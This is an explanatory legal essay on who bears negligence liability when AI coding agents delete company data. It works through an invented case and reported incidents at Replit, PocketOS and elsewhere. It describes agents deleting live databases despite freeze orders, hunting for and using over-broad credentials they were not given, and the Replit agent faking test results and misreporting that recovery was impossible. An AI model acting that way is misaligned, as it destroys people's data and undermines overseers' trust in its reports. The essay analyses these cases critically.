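# Who is negligent when an AI agent deletes a company's data: the employee, the employer or the vendor

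## The parties, their possible claims and what negligence requires

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carries them out with tools that, for example, run commands or send requests to a cloud provider. Companies give agents a growing share of their programming work, and in at least three reported incidents since July 2025 an agent has deleted live data or systems. Who pays for such a loss depends mostly on contract and negligence law. A party is negligent if it had a legal duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. As of December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on a deletion by an agent, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from decisions about employees, entrusted property, dangerous machines and automated systems.

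An invented company requires its engineers to use a coding agent every week. One engineer gives the agent a routine task and turns off the approval prompts that appear before each command. The agent finds a credential (a key or token that lets its holder act on a computer system) with full rights over the company's cloud account, and deletes the customer database and its backups. The company loses $2 million and its customers lose $1 million. The company's contract with the agent's maker caps the maker's liability at the fees the company has paid, which total $60,000.

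### How an agent comes to delete a database

An agent can delete a company's data without anyone acting maliciously or hacking in. Suppose it meets an obstacle during a task, such as a failed login. A new employee would probably ask a colleague, but an agent may look for another way in. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account by Anthropic, the firm behind that widely used coding agent, describes an agent that hit such an error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A token works for whoever presents it, but only for the actions it permits, known as its scope. If the scope includes deletion, a single command is enough, and the cloud host's system carries it out because the token is valid. The account also lists simpler mistakes, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test copy.

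An approval prompt gives a person the chance to stop the command, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed, and that users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans have run an automatic check instead of the prompts, though users who had already chosen another setting keep it. The engineer in the example is behaving much as other engineers do, which helps show that the engineer followed ordinary practice but doesn't settle whether the engineer took reasonable care.

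### Who might sue whom

Besides the employee, the employer and the customers, up to three vendors may have contributed to the deletion. The agent maker sells the product that the engineer ran. The model developer supplies the language model inside it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, found that agent makers largely get their models from outside firms, though one firm can fill both roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. The cloud host stores the database and executes the command. With so many contributors, a claimant may struggle to prove that any one of them caused the harm, which Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy briefing on agents and liability, calls the "many hands" problem. The briefing adds that firms that deploy a system often carry too much of the legal burden because they had little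 bargaining power over the contract.

The company's own $2 million loss and the customers' $1 million loss raise different questions of liability. The company chose the agent, wrote the rule about weekly use and signed the contract. If it sues the agent maker, a court will look first at that contract, and $60,000 is 3% of what the company lost. The customers made none of these choices and may never have heard of the agent. They presumably have a contract with the company but none with the agent maker or the model developer, so they would have to sue those firms in tort, the law of wrongs outside contract. Under the economic loss rule, customers usually can't recover purely financial loss in tort.

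| Claimant | Defendant | Loss | Likely ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Employee | $2 million | Careless work | The employee can seldom pay, and the employer required the tool |
| Employer | Agent maker | $2 million | Contract, negligence | The $60,000 cap and the employer's own fault |
| Employer | Model developer | $2 million | Negligence, product liability | Often no contract between them; the economic loss rule |
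| Employer | Cloud host | $2 million | Contract, negligence | The host's contract terms; the credential was valid |
| Customers | Employer | $1 million | Contract, negligence | The terms on which the customers signed up |
| Customers | Employee | $1 million | Negligence | Little money; doubtful whether the employee owed them care |
| Customers | Any of the three vendors | $1 million | Negligence, product liability | The economic loss rule |
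| Employer | Any of the three vendors | Whatever it has paid the customers | A share of the joint liability | The contract may cap this claim as well |

English lawyers draw the same distinction between claims in contract and claims outside it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* observes that a contract between provider and user will often allocate the risk, and that matters get harder without one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* summarises a January 2026 draft in which the Taskforce, an expert group, went further and said that disputes that depend on negligence may be rare in practice. That seems right for the company's claim against the agent maker, unless the maker's carelessness was gross enough to defeat the cap on its liability. It is less convincing for customers who want to sue someone other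 than the company because the company can't pay them.

### What negligence requires

A claimant in negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach, a causal link and a loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies these elements to AI agents one by one and concludes that the ordinary law handles such agents fairly well. American law teachers usually divide the causal link into two elements, making five in total.

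Duty comes first because carelessness creates no liability without it. According to Herbosch, software developers owe their users reliable software and adequate instructions for using it safely. But the duty of a party that uses an agent depends on its relationship to the victim, and using AI neither creates a duty nor raises the standard of care. In the example, the company most clearly owes a duty to its customers, whose records it undertook to keep.

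Breach means falling below the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Courts look to industry standards, best practice and official guidance, as Interface notes, and the open textbook publisher Lumen Learning adds that the answer is almost always one for the jury. The best-known attempt to make the standard precise came out of a wartime accident in New York harbour. A tug's crew adjusted the lines holding a row of barges. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, struck a tanker and sank, and the attendant who should have been aboard her was away. Was her owner careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered with three quantities: the burden B of a precaution, the probability P of the accident without it, and the size L of the resulting loss. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when

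B < P × L.

P and L are what a careful person would have estimated beforehand, so a later disaster proves neither. Each party also has its own B. For the company, it might be the trouble of issuing a narrower credential or keeping one backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. For the agent maker, it might be the burden of blocking destructive commands, including the irritation of customers whose harmless commands are also blocked. Juries seldom do the calculation, and nobody has good figures for P, but the formula is still useful because it directs attention to easy precautions against large losses. Herbosch applies it to agents, arguing that relying on one is acceptable when further oversight would cost more than it could be expected to save.

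Factual cause is the "but for" test, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* describes as a comparison with what would have happened had the defendant acted reasonably. A lawyer could argue that the engineer who turned off the prompts would have clicked "approve" anyway, so the missing prompts changed nothing. This defence is better than it looks. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of them stopped it. But the testers were working on somebody else's practice project, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check, so the figure may not be a good guide to how an engineer would respond to a command to delete a live customer database. The claimant would have a much easier argument about the credential, because the command would have failed,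 even with approval, if the credential's scope had been narrower.

The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. Interface argues that agents are unpredictable enough that many of their harms are unforeseeable, and therefore not obviously avoidable by taking more care. Herbosch replies that the legal test is only whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the category of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Part of this reply assumes that current AI handles only specific, limited tasks, which is a poor description of the coding agents of 2026. The reply still holds for deletion, because a tool that can run any command can run a delete command. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison named clearing a production database (the live one a business runs on) as a standard example of accidental damage by agents. An engineer who let an agent run without restrictions that month could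 hardly call such a deletion unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which credential the agent would find.

The last element is a loss that the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage clearly qualify. But the $3 million loss in the example consists of rebuilding costs, interrupted business and deleted records, and a court may well class most of it as purely financial.

Under strict liability, a claimant would have much less to prove, because the defendant is liable however careful it was. The law professor Ryan Calo predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least while the courts regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show what was wrong with the testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms of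 reasonable practice are still forming.

### Sharing the blame and answering for others

Several parties can be negligent at once, including the claimant. Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss according to each party's percentage of blame. If a jury puts 40% of the blame on the company and 60% on the agent maker, the company's $2 million claim falls to $1.2 million, and the cap then reduces it to $60,000. Many American states award nothing to a claimant who bears more than half the blame, some also award nothing at exactly half, and a few award nothing to a claimant with any fault. English law reduces the award when the claimant is partly at fault. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's illustration of a user who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it has serious and avoidable hazards, and who would probably recover less as a result.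 The customers in the example did nothing careless, so their claim is not reduced, and the percentages affect only how the defendants divide the loss.

A company can be liable for its own negligence and for somebody else's. Gabison and Xian list careless selection and careless supervision as the usual forms of the company's own negligence. Leaving a credential with full rights where an agent could find it would be a fault of this sort, and requiring engineers to use the agent weekly without any rule about how might be one too. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. A customer relying on this doctrine need only prove that the engineer was careless in turning off the prompts. The engineer remains liable too.

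An employee's fault can also reduce the damages an employer recovers from someone else. The owner of the *Anna C* sought compensation for its sunken barge, but the absent attendant was its own employee. According to the rule summarised in Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the damages for the barge had to be reduced in proportion. By the same reasoning, when the company sues the agent maker for its $2 million, the maker can rely on the engineer's carelessness to reduce the damages.

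### Why nobody can sue the agent

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe a duty or appear as a defendant. It also has no money, though that is a smaller obstacle. Nonhuman entities can be legal persons, and Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that corporations, ships and municipalities all are. Legislatures could add AI to the list, but Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes denying it personhood. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) is in the chapter on parties to civil actions and expressly does not change the status of corporations.

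England reaches the same result without a statute. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the taskforce's final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which came out on 7 July 2026. As Freshfields explains, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and can't themselves be liable. According to Mishcon de Reya, an employer therefore can't be vicariously liable for an AI, because vicarious liability requires another *person* who is liable, but it may be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. The statement doesn't bind any court, but English judges are likely to consider it.

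Gabison and Xian, writing about American law, lean toward the opposite view. They suggest that as agents grow more autonomous, they resemble service providers more than products, and that a negligence rule, with possible vicarious liability for whoever delegates the task, may suit them better. They concede that current agents don't meet all the criteria of an agent in the ordinary sense, starting with the ability to consent to the relationship. The disagreement matters when every human took reasonable care and the agent deleted the data anyway. On the English view, the customers then have no claim in negligence unless the company owed a duty it could not delegate, like a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an agent counted as something like an employee, the company might have to pay. The customers in the example probably don't need that argument, since a person turned off the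 prompts and somebody left the credential within the agent's reach.

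## Replit, July 2025: when deletion by an agent became foreseeable

Whether the employee, employer or vendor was careless depends partly on what they should have expected. For most of the software business, deletion by an agent arguably became foreseeable on 18 July 2025, when Jason Lemkin posted on X that a coding agent had deleted his company's database.

### What happened to Lemkin's database

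Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service for "vibe coding", in which customers describe an application in ordinary English and an agent writes and runs it. Replit aimed the product at people who can't program. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Replit's slogan, "The safest place for vibe coding", and its story of an operations manager with no coding skills who saved his company $145,000. Lemkin loved the service at first. By his seventh day he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, and he said he didn't mind. The next day he complained that the agent had hidden bugs behind invented data and false test reports, and then he found that it had deleted the database.

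By SaaStr's count, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) describes this as a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing on the live system is supposed to change. But the freeze existed only as a request in the chat, and SaaStr later said Replit's architecture made a real one impossible. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on a service like Replit. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

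The agent could reach live data because a Replit application at the time used a single database for both development and real customers. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some queries and then ran destructive commands, with nothing separating its work from the live records. SaaStr partly accepts blame, explaining that it never imagined the two databases would be the same. For a negligence claim, the shared database matters more than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

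Most of the attention went to the agent's messages, in which it described a catastrophic failure and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and on 19 July he posted that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes, so a customer who had read the guide would have known to try. The agent's apology is weak evidence, both because the agent was wrong about the rollback and because a language model generates such explanations after the event, often in reply to an angry question.

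Most of the story comes from Lemkin alone, although Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion. The Stack noted that Lemkin never published his full prompts, and doubted that a project a few days old counted as "production". The accounts also seem to differ on what Lemkin's eleven warnings to the agent were about, which would matter in court. SaaStr says he gave them in capital letters about the freeze. The Register has him mentioning them in a video about the agent's other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. If the warnings concerned invented data, they would be much weaker evidence that the agent had defied an order to leave the database alone. The chat logs would show what the warnings were about.

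Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Over the weekend, Replit began giving applications separate development and production databases. It also promised a chat-only mode for planning, better restoration and an agent that could consult Replit's own documentation. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and a full review of the incident, according to CPO Magazine. Since Lemkin got his data back, a refund might be most of what a court would have awarded him, because negligence requires a loss and a few wasted days on an experimental project are hard to value in money.

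Replit's main fix is still in place. The company now tells customers that once they publish an application, the editor keeps using the development database, so further work doesn't directly change live data. In American federal courts, a claimant can't use this quick repair to prove negligence, but the court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

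A claimant would have a stronger argument from what Replit knew before the deletion. Some customers had been asking since January 2025 how to keep a staging database separate from the live one. Replit's product announcement *May 16, 2025* (2025) presented a release devoted to safety and security, including previews of the checkpoints that users can return to. A company that lets users undo database changes must expect some of those changes to be bad.

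### How the risk became common knowledge

Within days, Vanlightly came across a second case, in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a man who was only trying it out. An incident involving Amazon's Kiro followed in December 2025. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS said that an agent had deleted the company's live database and backups (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*).

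Ordinary computer users also reported deletions by agents. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov said that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general computer work, had deleted about 15 years of family photos. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records this as an allegation.

The September 2026 case has the most alarming numbers but the weakest evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the claim came from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the deletion to a Windows directory junction, a folder that points to another folder. The developer had made a test copy of the project, and the junction reportedly led the agent to treat the original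 files as part of its task. The local Git history, from which a programmer would normally restore lost work, was also deleted.

Two months later William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, went to lunch while Claude renumbered some pages. He came back and found it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he told the story as a public service announcement.

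| Incident | Instruction | What the agent could reach | What the owner recovered | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Make no changes | One database for development and live use | The data, by rollback | Lemkin; Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| Claude Cowork, February 2026 | Tidy a desktop and delete temporary Office files | The family's photo folder, through terminal commands | The photos, through iCloud | Davidov alone |
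| Claude Code, September 2026 | Change only the copy | The original files and the local Git history | Not reported | One anonymous post, now deleted |
| Claude, November 2026 | Renumber pages in old lecture notes | Other course files; the exact permissions are not public | The files, through Dropbox | Baude alone |

This material would hardly help a court find out what happened to the 48,218 files, but it could still be evidence of foreseeability. A report can put people on notice even if some of its details are false, provided it is credible enough that a careful person would check their own arrangements. American courts are generally more willing to admit earlier accidents as proof of notice than as proof of a defect. The Reddit post would still be poor evidence of notice, since few employers can have seen it. The Replit story is much better evidence, because the business press covered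 it within a week and the vendor confirmed it.

The incidents also showed that an instruction in a prompt is a weak safeguard. In the Replit and September cases, the user had expressly forbidden the change and the agent made it anyway. Cross sensibly concludes that an owner who wants a file left alone should not give the agent permission to write to it. Owners who recovered their data used a rollback, iCloud or Dropbox, and Lemkin did so against the agent's advice.

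These incidents don't show how often agents delete data, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of sessions that go well. A list of incidents therefore can't supply the probability in Learned Hand's formula, but a rough estimate is enough when the precaution is cheap. Suppose the company in the invented example could have narrowed the agent's credential for $3,000 of an engineer's time. With $3 million at stake, that is worth doing if it removes a risk of more than one in a thousand, so the company would have to be very confident in its agent to justify skipping it.

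### Whether the exact mechanism must be foreseeable

A defendant will want to describe the accident in as much detail as possible, and will argue that no one could have predicted that an agent under a freeze would respond to an empty query result by wiping a table of executives. The claimant will say only that an agent with access to a live database may damage it. Both descriptions are accurate, but almost any accident is unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail, and every accident is foreseeable if the description is as general as "software sometimes fails".

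Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that how specifically American courts require a harm to have been foreseeable depends on which element of negligence they are considering. For breach, the jury considers the risk that the conduct created and needn't ask whether anyone could have predicted the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because both exposed other people to the same dangers. By the same reasoning, two engineers who give their agents the same unrestricted credential are equally careless, even if one agent deletes a scratch file and the other deletes the customer database.

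Juries look harder at the actual events when they reach proximate cause, the part of causation that cuts off liability for remote consequences. Abungu quotes *Tetro v. Town of Stratford*, a 1983 Connecticut decision in which the court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claimant can lose if the chain of events was strange enough, but courts have accepted some very strange ones. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger, and the court held the injury foreseeable. English law isn't obviously stricter. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which Abungu also cites, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable from such a lamp, even if an explosion wasn't.

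Abungu sees the difficulty in duty, which a judge decides and which can end a case before a jury hears it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissent would have treated foreseeability as a question of causation for the jury. American states still disagree. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, and Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong policy reasons count against it. New York judges look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a developer an early chance to win by describing the failure narrowly.

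Abungu wants courts like New York's to use a broad category instead. For the purposes of duty, they would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it came from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause. Abungu argues that developers chose to build systems they can't fully predict, because such systems perform better, and so shouldn't escape liability by pleading unpredictability.

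That argument is weaker for coding agents. Abungu says that developers could have used more transparent methods, such as decision trees, with some loss of accuracy. But no decision tree can do a programmer's job, so the only choice was whether to sell a coding agent at all. A company whose data was deleted doesn't need to argue that selling one was negligent. Replit's main fix was to put the live database out of the agent's reach, and it could have done that without knowing when or why an agent might delete data.

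Abungu's proposal also does not cover deleted data. It applies only to personal injury claims against developers and expressly excludes purely economic loss, partly because the law has long protected people's physical safety more strongly than their finances. A company that has lost $2 million can still use the reasoning about levels of description, but not the law's special concern for injured people.

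The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, offers a more practical way to choose the level of detail. Under its test, a court identifies the risks that made the conduct careless and decides whether the harm came from one of them. Giving an agent an unrestricted credential is careless because the agent may use it destructively. If the agent then deletes the database, the harm comes from that risk, even if the agent found the credential in an unusual way.

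### Why foreseeability doesn't settle who was at fault

Even if a court accepts the broad description, it still has to decide who was careless. Abungu concedes that a developer found to owe a duty could still avoid liability by showing that it designed, tested and released its agent with reasonable care. The difficulty is greater when an employer sues a vendor. By late 2026 the employer, the engineer and the vendor could all foresee a deletion, so foreseeability doesn't help a court choose among them. It may even hurt the employer, because every news story it produces to show what the vendor should have known also shows what the employer should have known when it handed over the credential. Under comparative fault, that reduces the award.

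In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that juries may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and urges them to document their risk controls. The prediction is plausible, but such a jury would be reasoning backwards from the accident to the fault. Abungu notes that American courts try to avoid this kind of hindsight by asking what the defendant knew, or should have known, at the time, so the date of the deletion matters.

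Replit knew that each customer's application ran on a single database and that its agent could write to it, so the deletion was probably foreseeable to Replit before it happened. Lemkin, a businessman using a product sold to people who couldn't program, had less reason to expect it. A professional engineer would have had little excuse for not expecting it, because programmers were keeping test and live databases apart long before language models to guard against accidental deletion by people. An employer with no technical staff could reasonably have relied on the vendor's assurances in June 2025. By August a software company could hardly have done so, though a dental practice might reasonably have relied on them for longer.

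By late 2026, ignorance of these risks is a bad defence for anyone who uses or sells agents for professional programming. An employer should know that telling an agent to leave something alone may not work, and that the company needs a backup the agent can't reach. An engineer should know to check an agent's claims about whether data is recoverable. Agent makers should expect customers to switch off approval prompts, since customers often do, according to Anthropic's own figures.

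A defendant might reply that the Replit agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since surpassed. This is a fair argument that such deletions are now less likely, and a vendor with good test results for its current model should produce them. But reports of agents deleting data have continued, and an employer that relies on this argument would need some evidence that its own agent no longer deletes data it shouldn't.

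If the deletion in the invented example happens in late 2026, neither the company, the engineer nor the agent maker could plausibly defend itself by calling the deletion unforeseeable. In June 2025, the company would have had a somewhat better excuse for its rule about weekly use, but the engineer would still have had to explain why an experimental tool could reach the live database. Foreseeability doesn't settle how to divide the $3 million of losses, which will depend on the precautions each party could have taken.

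## PocketOS, April 2026: what care each party owed

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Four companies contributed, and each could have taken at least one precaution that it didn't. PocketOS ran the agent, Anysphere's Cursor, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database. PocketOS and Railway both published detailed accounts, so we can consider what a careful company would have done in each party's place.

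### From a failed login to a lost database

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a block of storage. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The agent sent one volumeDelete request, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database, along with its backups.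 By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

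Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the command and on how the agent found the token, but differs on several points that would matter in court.

| Point | Crane, 25 April | Railway, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the token | Customers couldn't limit any token by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed; this one had the broadest scope on offer |
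| Warning | None when he created the token | The process didn't make the right choice obvious |
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | Railway also kept copies offsite; the customer's backups only looked unavailable |
| Route the agent took | The same access model Railway was promoting to users of AI agents | A direct call to an old part of the API, bypassing the connection built for agents |

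Each side is partly right about the token. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the most thorough criticism of PocketOS, describes creating a Railway token to see the options. The narrowest kind covered one environment of one project but allowed any action there. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists the same kinds. So Crane could have kept a token away from the live environment, but he couldn't have limited one to managing domains. If he needed the token to manage the live service's domains, even the narrowest one could have been used to delete the live database. This weakens Railway's point that "the right scope existed."

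### What PocketOS could have done

PocketOS could have kept the token out of any file the agent could read. Without a valid token, the command would have failed and no data would have been lost. PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup somewhere other than Railway, which wouldn't have stopped the deletion but would have limited the harm to a short disruption. Advice on offsite backups was easy to find. Months earlier, tlonny had asked on Railway's customer forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, what would happen if someone accidentally wiped the live volume, and another user had replied with a link to a template for offsite backups.

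The Daily WTF blames PocketOS for both omissions and for not reading the documentation. Railway's *Backups* page included the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in February 2026, two months before the deletion. Crane complains that Railway had buried it. It is in a list of caveats at the bottom of the page, but the page is short, and a company that depends on a backup feature ought to read the page that describes it.

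Some of the criticism goes beyond the evidence. The Daily WTF assumes that PocketOS kept the token in its source code and had turned off Cursor's approvals. Crane wrote only that the token was in an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab wrote only that it was on the user's machine. Neither says what the approval settings were. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says the developer gave the model access to the live environment, which is true only in the sense that somebody left the token where the model could get it.

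PocketOS's best defence is that Crane reasonably believed a token for managing domains could only manage domains. Railway has more or less conceded that its process was confusing, and *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, posted by a customer, jjao, months before the deletion, called the page for creating tokens "slightly unintuitive". This defence answers the charge that the token was too broad fairly well, but it is weak against the charge that PocketOS failed to secure the token, because even a token that only controls domains would let a stranger take a company's website offline. The defence also doesn't address the backups. The Daily WTF infers from the three-month-old copy that PocketOS had once made backups outside Railway's volumes and then stopped. If that is right, PocketOS could hardly argue that the precaution was too much trouble.

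Crane also stresses that PocketOS had paid for the best model on the market and had written explicit safety rules for it. After the Replit incident, a software company should have known that written rules are a weak safeguard, and Crane concludes that they are only advisory. Crane, the founder, created the token himself, so any carelessness in creating it can be attributed to PocketOS without relying on a doctrine about employees.

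### What the vendors could have done

Anysphere could have designed Cursor to require a person's approval before the agent sent a destructive command to an outside service. Crane quotes Cursor documentation advertising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment. Such a guardrail, if working, would have saved the database if it had recognised the command and the user had refused approval. But nothing stopped the command. The Daily WTF explains that Cursor requires approval when an agent uses another company's tools, unless the customer has put those tools on an approved list. That setting may not be the relevant one, because the agent didn't use Railway's tools for agents. It ran curl, an everyday program for sending web requests, and a separate setting may govern ordinary commands.

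Anysphere's defence depends on whether approvals were on and whether anyone approved the command, which is not known. If PocketOS had switched approvals off, Anysphere can argue that its customer chose the risk. If a person saw the command and approved it, that person bears much of the blame. If approvals were on and no prompt appeared, Cursor failed to do what Anysphere advertised, and PocketOS would have a good case in negligence, subject to the limits in Cursor's contract.

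Crane also lists earlier accidents with Cursor. In December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything. An agent had kept running commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The acknowledgement is useful evidence of what Anysphere knew. The Daily WTF argues that the list counts against Crane, because well-known dangers made it more foolish to let the agent loose. That argument depends on evidence that PocketOS knew, or should have known, about these accidents before 24 April, and Crane may have collected them afterwards.

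Anthropic, as the model developer, had less control over what happened but unusually specific warning. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Opus 4.6 in February, described the model as "at times overly agentic" when coding or operating a computer, and as taking risky actions without asking permission. The American Bazaar reported before the deletion that in testing the model had used a GitHub token that wasn't its own and a Slack token it found in its environment. The agent did something very similar at PocketOS. Anthropic judged that none of the problems had reached a concerning level, and released the model.

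Anthropic could have trained the model harder against this behaviour, or delayed its release until it had. PocketOS would struggle to prove that either would have prevented this particular deletion, since more training usually makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Anthropic's best defence is that it disclosed the problem to companies that were in a better position to deal with it. Anysphere decided which commands the agent could run, and PocketOS decided which files it could read. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar rule in American law, under which a prescription drug manufacturer can discharge its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor. Yao applies the idea to systems that advise professionals. Extending it to Anysphere would be harder to justify, because a doctor examines the patient before prescribing, whereas Anysphere had presumably never seen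 PocketOS's files.

Of the four parties, Railway could have taken the most effective precaution. It waited 48 hours before destroying the data when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but destroyed the data immediately when the instruction came through its API. If the delay had also applied to the API, Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes of noticing it.

Railway can answer that the request carried a valid token, and that customers' automated scripts rely on commands running when they arrive. The Daily WTF criticises Railway's tokens but supports it on this point, saying that most cloud hosts don't ask for confirmation of API commands. This is a reasonable defence of not asking for confirmation. It is a weaker defence of the missing delay, because a script can request a delayed deletion and carry on without waiting.

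Railway may also have been careless after the deletion. It had an offsite copy, and the recovery took half an hour once the right people were talking, so most of the disruption happened while a usable copy existed. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes. His post is unclear about what happened next. It quotes a reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper hadn't responded in public. A court assessing damages would want to know when someone at Railway who could order a recovery learned of the problem. Railway could respond that it keeps offsite copies for its own disasters and never promised customers the use of them.

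### The Hand formula with numbers in it

Suppose that narrower credentials and separate backups would cost a company $20,000 a year, and that without them it runs a 2% chance each year of a $3 million loss. These figures are invented. The expected loss is

P × L = 0.02 × $3,000,000 = $60,000.

That is three times the cost of the precautions. Assuming they would remove the whole risk, the company is negligent under Learned Hand's formula if it omits them, though a low enough probability of loss would change that result.

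| Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Omitting $20,000 of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3,000 | Reasonable |
| 0.5% | $15,000 | Reasonable |
| 0.67% | $20,000 | Borderline |
| 2% | $60,000 | Careless |
| 5% | $150,000 | Careless |

The dividing line is an annual probability of B ÷ L, or 1 in 150. If the company uses its agent 250 days a year, that is one catastrophic deletion in 37,500 days of use. Nobody can say with confidence whether the actual rate is higher or lower, and the lawyers on each side would hire an expert to estimate it.

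The precautions are better assessed separately, because one may be worth its cost when another is not. Suppose the credentials account for $3,000 of the cost and the backups for $17,000, and that narrower credentials cut the chance of a deletion from 2% to 0.5%. The credentials then save $45,000 a year in expected losses, far more than they cost. Backups would reduce the damage from any remaining deletion from $3 million to $300,000, which saves 0.5% of $2.7 million, or $13,500, less than they cost. On these figures, a company could defend its lack of separate backups only if it had narrowed its credentials. In practice backups are worth more than this, because they also protect against fires, hackers and employees' mistakes. But a claimant would still do well to concentrate on the cheapest precaution the defendant omitted.

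The result also depends on whose losses count. If the customers sue, the company may argue that only the customers' $1 million in losses is relevant, and 2% of that is $20,000, the same as the cost of the precautions. Legal scholars disagree about whether a defendant's risk to itself should count when somebody else is suing.

The chance of disaster at any one customer may be tiny, but a vendor can protect all its customers with one repair. If 10,000 customers each face a 0.01% yearly chance of losing $100,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API within days of the deletion, so the work can't have been very expensive. *Operational Agency* (2026) connects the formula to the test American courts use for defective products, which is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Railway already had such a design in the 48-hour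 delay on its website.

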